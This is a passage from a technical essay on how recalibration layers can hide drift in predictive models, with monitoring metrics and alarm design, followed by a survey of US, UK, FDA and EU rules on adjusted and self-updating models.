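Random error also adds to this sum. With 500 fresh cases per refit, the slope in the running example has a standard error of about 0.07 before the drift. Even on stable data, ten refits would produce steps that add up to about 0.8, nearly as much as the whole drift. The net change is therefore a better basis for an alarm, although the sum helps to explain an alarm once it has been raised.

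Isotonic regression has no slope or intercept, so the team can instead keep a fixed list of raw scores and record how far their corrected values have moved since launch. In the example, they moved by 0.3 on average. This measure also misses drift that cancels out between groups.

### Skill beside calibration

Reports should include the Brier score and the AUC alongside the calibration error. After the drift, the corrected scores are barely better than giving every case the average risk, with their advantage in Brier score down from 0.16 to 0.01.

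With balanced outcomes, such a loss shows up quickly. In a batch of 100 cases, the Brier score rises by 0.15, while its standard error at launch is about 0.024. Detection takes much longer when outcomes are rare, since 100 cases contain only about one event if the event rate is 1%. Both measures can also change for harmless reasons, such as a new event rate or a more uniform group of patients.

Feng and colleagues call the AUC easy to interpret but slow to reveal a change. They compare three standards for a model that predicts readmissions:

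- The share of correct predictions, among positive and among negative ones, stays above set limits for all patients together.
- The same shares stay above set limits in each of several named subgroups.
- No subgroup of any kind receives risks that are more extreme than its true risk by more than a set tolerance.

Each standard is stricter than the one before it and more sensitive to drift, but its breaches are harder to interpret. A breach of the strictest standard may involve a very small group, or may come from a fault that was present at launch.

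### Subgroups and separate outcomes

Subgroup reports catch drift that averages out across the population, but they also raise the risk of false alarms. If a team tests ten independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. Testing each group at 0.5% keeps the total below 5% but makes real drift harder to detect, especially in small groups. Feng and colleagues consider it unclear how powerful such a monitor would be. Subgroup monitoring also can't find drift in a group that nobody has defined.

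The team should reserve some outcomes for monitoring and never refit the calibration layer on them, because a layer looks well calibrated on the outcomes it was fitted to. Splitting the outcomes at random keeps the two sets separate, but it slows down both monitoring and refitting because each gets fewer outcomes.

Splitting the outcome data between the calibration layer and the monitor does not help when the recorded outcomes are wrong. If a hospital starts to record a diagnosis differently, the change affects both halves of the data, so the monitor will not detect errors the layer has learned from it.

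### A limit on total correction

The last part of the design is a limit on how far the layer may move from its launch values before a person has to review the base model. The team can set this limit by working backwards from the worst performance it would accept. Suppose an AUC below 0.80 is unacceptable. In the example, the AUC reaches 0.80 when the event rates are 80% and 20%, at a slope of 0.63. A limit of 0.3 on the change in slope leaves some margin. In the thirty-step drift, it would trigger a review at the eighth step, with the AUC at 0.82. The relation between slope and AUC differs between models, so each team has to work it out from its own data.

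The intercept needs a separate and wider limit. An outbreak that doubles everyone's odds moves it by 0.69 without making the ranking any worse.

When the layer reaches its limit, the team could freeze it there. The corrected scores would then show the drift, with their ECE rising to 0.22 by the time the event rates reached 60% and 40%. But users would get worse probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.29 instead of 0.24. It is usually better to let the layer continue and set a deadline for the review, since the log preserves the evidence anyway. Freezing makes sense if the team has ignored reviews before.

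Reviewers also shouldn't adopt the current slope as the new baseline unless the model still meets its original performance standard. Otherwise the reset hides the drift, as it does with control charts.

### Which parts would raise an alarm

The table compares the drift in the example with a harmless change, in which the outcome becomes more common and every case's odds double. The layer has adjusted completely in both cases.

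| Measure | At launch | After the drift | If all odds double instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, corrected scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, raw scores | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Brier score, reference version | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Brier score, corrected scores | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.086 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Slope of the layer | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Intercept of the layer | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

After the drift, every measure except the corrected ECE and the intercept would trigger an alarm. If the drift is the same in all subgroups, the calibration report for each subgroup also shows no problem, even though its AUC falls. If all the odds double instead, the raw ECE and the intercept change, the Brier score of the corrected scores improves slightly, and the model is as useful as before.

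The main objection to this design is that raw outputs can drift harmlessly, as in this example, and each additional chart adds its own false alarms. Six charts that each give one false alarm per 1,000 cases could together give one about every 170 cases, and staff who receive that many will soon stop reading them.

Monitoring should separate alarms that call for an investigation from alarms that take the model out of use. A change in the raw scores, the reference version or the calibration layer's coefficients should only start an investigation. Feng and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a quality assurance team looks for the cause and decides whether to update the model, repair the data feed or do something else. The model stays in use during the investigation because its corrected outputs may still be good.

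The team should stop the model only when a measure of what users currently receive, such as the calibration or skill of the corrected scores, falls below a minimum the team set in advance. Guan and colleagues use a rule of this kind, which signals when performance falls more than a chosen margin below its value at validation.

If only two charts can stop the model, and each gives one false alarm per 10,000 cases, a false stop would happen about once every 5,000 cases. Making false alarms rarer delays detection only slightly when drift is large. In the example, the share of wrong predictions rises from 10% to 40%, and the layer does not change this share. For a chart of these errors, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 7 cases. The delay is longer when drift is slow, but the investigation alarms then have more time to detect the drift.

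### Bank rules in the United States

The main rules on adjusted models were not written with calibration layers in mind, so applying them takes some interpretation. The oldest and most explicit are in SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

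Under the FDIC (2024) version of the guidance, banks were to analyse overrides, which are cases where staff ignore, change or reverse a model's output based on their own judgement. The guidance says that overrides that are frequent or consistently improve performance are often a sign that the model itself needs revision. Similar reasoning applies to a calibration layer, even though its corrections are automatic. If the layer's corrections keep growing, that can be a sign of a problem in the base model, though it may only reflect a change in the outcome rate.

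SR 11-7 also recommended measuring performance both before and after an adjustment. In "parallel outcomes analysis", a bank compares the original and adjusted models' forecasts with what happened. If the adjusted model does no better than the original, it probably needs further changes or a complete redesign.

This comparison alone would not have caught the drift in the example. The corrected scores have an error of 0.24, against 0.33 for the raw scores, so the adjustment passes easily even though the model has lost nearly all of its skill. Both values have to be compared with the error at launch, which was 0.09. The guidance also called for tests of ranking and limits on acceptable error, so a bank that followed the rest of it would probably have noticed the drift.

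The guidance warned against relying on complaints from users, who are less likely to challenge a model when its results favour them. They are probably also less likely to challenge a calibration layer that keeps the monthly report from showing problems.

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends comparing outputs with outcomes, and it lists overlays (adjustments on top of a model), recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses to poor performance. It no longer mentions the analysis of overrides or the parallel test of original and adjusted forecasts. A bank that monitors only its corrected forecasts could therefore comply with the new guidance more easily than with SR 11-7.

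The new guidance also has less force. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, and the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

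### Bank rules in the United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), which took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

SS1/23 deals at length with "post-model adjustments", which include overlays, overrides and any other change to a model's output that makes up for something the model misses. When firms report results for a decision, the PRA expects them to show the figures with and without the adjustments. An independent reviewer should look for the root cause of the problem being adjusted for. Firms should also define triggers so that prolonged use of an adjustment leads to validation and repair, and consider whether recurring adjustments point to a flawed model.

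A bank might argue that its calibration layer is part of the model. The model would then fall under the rules for "dynamic" models, which recalibrate themselves. For material changes, including those that build up over time, the PRA expects firms to compare the output before and after the change with actual outcomes. Under SS1/23, the PRA therefore expects firms to assess performance both before and after correction, whether the layer counts as part of the model or as an adjustment to it, as long as the change is material.

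That condition could have let small changes go untested. In the thirty-step drift, each refit moves the corrected scores by one percentage point, which a bank could reasonably call immaterial. When the PRA published the principles in 2023, it explained that firms must manage the risk of small recalibrations adding up to a material change that nobody has tested. Some firms had objected that automatic retesting would take too much computing power, for instance in algorithmic trading. This objection is weak for calibration layers, because applying an old slope and intercept to stored scores takes almost no computation.

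SS1/23 could encourage masking because the PRA lists recalibration among the possible remedies when a model exceeds the tolerance for poor performance. A bank could recalibrate, bring the model back within tolerance and close the case. Whether it then finds the underlying fault depends on the root-cause review and the triggers for prolonged use.

The PRA discussed AI models with 21 firms in October 2025. Its slides for these meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), recommended tracking changes that are individually immaterial. They warned that checks every six months may be too rare for a model that recalibrates itself, and that some models may deteriorate too quickly to repair in time. Firms should therefore consider measurable triggers for revalidation, fallback models approved in advance and, in extreme cases, kill switches. A fallback model makes it much easier to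 act on a stop alarm. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) left these expectations unchanged and clarified that firms do not have to meet them to get permission to use an internal model.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-based devices seek approval for future updates in advance. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with an approved plan does not have to submit a new application for updates the plan covers.

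A plan describes the intended changes, the tests each change must pass and the risks involved. The FDA's December 2024 text covers both manual and automatic updates, so a plan could include a calibration layer that updates automatically. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria before making any change. If it releases an update that fails them, selling the device would generally be illegal.

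The same text supports keeping monitoring data separate, since it recommends that test data be independent of training and tuning data and generally come from different sites. An updating layer that learns from one hospital's patients would be hard to test this way, because its correction may be right only for that hospital.

The general provisions call for evidence that the changed device meets its criteria, but they do not require hospitals or manufacturers to report raw and corrected performance side by side in routine use. A manufacturer could include this comparison in its plan, along with a limit on the calibration layer's total change, and the FDA would then review both.

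Small refits may fall outside the plan, because the plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application. For lesser changes, manufacturers mainly have to keep a record. The general provisions contain no warning like the PRA's that small recalibrations can add up. The law does fix a reference point in one case, when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one that has a plan. The comparison must use the existing device as it was before any changes under the plan.

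Regulators elsewhere are adopting similar plans. The IMDRF (2026), an international forum of medical device regulators, describes the same three components and also requires acceptance criteria to be set in advance.

### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to check that the systems still comply with the Act. It does not specifically require data on performance both before and after correction. Under Article 43, changes that a provider planned and documented at the first conformity assessment do not require a new assessment, which is similar to the American approach.

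An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review (July 2026). Post-market monitoring checks compliance with those duties, so in practice it will start to matter on the same dates.

The Act places the monitoring duty on the provider, but the organisation using the system may add a calibration layer. If a hospital recalibrates a purchased model and sends back only corrected risks and outcomes, the provider could conclude that the model is still well calibrated while its raw scores get worse. The hospital would prevent this by sending the raw scores as well.
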